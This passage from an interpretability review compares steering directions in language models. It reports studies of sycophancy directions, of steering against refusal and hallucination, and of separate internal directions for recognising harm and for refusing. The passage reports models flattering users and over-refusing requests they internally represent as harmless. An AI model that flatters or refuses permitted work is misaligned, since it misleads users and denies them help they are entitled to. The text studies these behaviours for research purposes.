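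Stronger steering tends to have larger side effects. Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged over all layers, including many where steering did little. Siu and colleagues instead searched for the layer and strength with the greatest effect on the target, normally rejecting settings that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. Without this check, steering became more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled. Steering only on relevant prompts reduced the side effects but did not eliminate them.

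The praise results for Llama 3.1 8B fit the same pattern, because the largest intended change in the table above came with the largest side effect. The raw strengths can't be compared between studies, since a strength of 4 makes a larger change when the direction is longer. Testing Vennemeyer and colleagues' directions on the 18 datasets would show how selective they remain when side effects are measured more widely.

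### Steering a behaviour and explaining it

A direction that changes a behaviour isn't necessarily the one a model normally uses to produce it. For example, a model might normally become sycophantic through small changes in a dozen features, but a large change in just one of them could have the same result.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, examined this difference for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering against sycophancy lowered an AI judge's average score from 80.2 to 38.7. About 4% of the available connections in the later layers were enough to carry nearly all of this effect.

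They then tested how much the direction contributed when nobody was steering. They ran the same questions with instructions to be sycophantic and with instructions not to be. In the sycophantic run, they replaced only the coordinate along the direction with its value from the other run:

$$h' = h_{\text{syc}} + \hat w\,\big[\hat w\cdot(h_{\text{non}}-h_{\text{syc}})\big].$$

Replacing only the activation's coordinate along the direction removed 29.7% of the instructions' effect on the model's preference for sycophantic answers. Replacing everything except that coordinate removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole activation removed 80.8%. The direction is therefore part of how the model becomes sycophantic, but most of the effect involves something else.

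Refusal depended much more on a single direction. After the researchers disrupted the connections that supply the refusal coordinate, restoring that coordinate alone recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal signal (95% interval 90.7–97.6%). This figure can't be compared directly with the 29.7%, because this test repaired artificial damage while the other compared two natural instructions. The study also covers only one model, and the refusal figure measures the model's readiness to begin a refusal, not its complete answers.

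A steering experiment can thus show that a model is able to produce one behaviour without another. Replacing coordinates in one natural run with those from another is a more direct test of whether the behaviours separate in ordinary use.

### Recognising harm and refusing

A model may answer a harmful request because it fails to recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. The signal detection analysis described earlier uses the model's behaviour to separate these cases, with $d'$ measuring recognition and $c$ measuring the refusal threshold. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar distinction in models' activations. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

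Strengthening either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't show that the directions did different things. The team therefore asked models to judge whether a request could cause harm. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made them judge harmless requests as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction generally left their judgements unchanged.

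The second result is harder to interpret because the correct answer for a harmless request was "No", a word the refusal direction may encourage. In the discussion of their online summary, also titled *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers acknowledge that this direction may work mainly by producing refusal words. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about a decision to decline.

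Newer models show a similar separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a cosine of at most 0.10 at every layer of a multilingual model. In that model, harm is most distinct in the middle layers, and the change that accompanies refusal grows in the later ones.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of harm, while refusal directions were more consistent. A model might recognise fraud and weapons in different ways but use much the same process to refuse both, which could explain why refusal behaves almost like one dimension across harm categories.

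For developers, the distinction matters most when a model over-refuses. Zhao and colleagues found that models sometimes refused requests that they internally represented as harmless. Training such a model to recognise harm better would not address the problem, because the error is in how it decides to refuse.

### Overlap within a model and correlation across models

A low cosine is weak evidence by itself, because directions in a large space rarely overlap much. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. The values of 0.07 and 0.1 are low, but still larger than chance would usually produce. The drop from 0.99 to 0.07 for the two kinds of agreement is more informative, because their representations were almost identical and became clearly distinct.

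Directions at right angles can also represent properties that nearly always occur together, such as harmfulness and refusal in a well-trained model, which refuses mostly harmful requests. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) includes a general proof that a right angle between two directions doesn't guarantee that the coordinates along them are statistically independent. Correlated features may even be more likely to end up at right angles. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) cites experiments in which toy models tended to arrange them that way, possibly because it keeps features that are active together from interfering with each other.

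A high cosine similarity between two directions can also be misleading. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025) found that a sycophancy direction overlapped most with an extraversion direction in small models. They had not yet tested whether changing one affected the other, and they note that more varied wording in their examples might reduce the overlap.

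These angles don't determine how scores vary from one model to another. If the honesty and refusal directions were at right angles in all eight models in the invented table, the two scores would still correlate at 0.8, because the developers who put more work into one also put more into the other. Models can also have similar internals but very different scores. Pandey compared Llama 3.1 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base but newer post-training. Sycophancy fell tenfold, but the heads shared between sycophancy and judging false statements remained.

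Low overlap means that a developer can change one property at that layer without directly changing the other, but training may still link the two. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that deliberately links the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that the model is more likely to refuse when it recognises harm.
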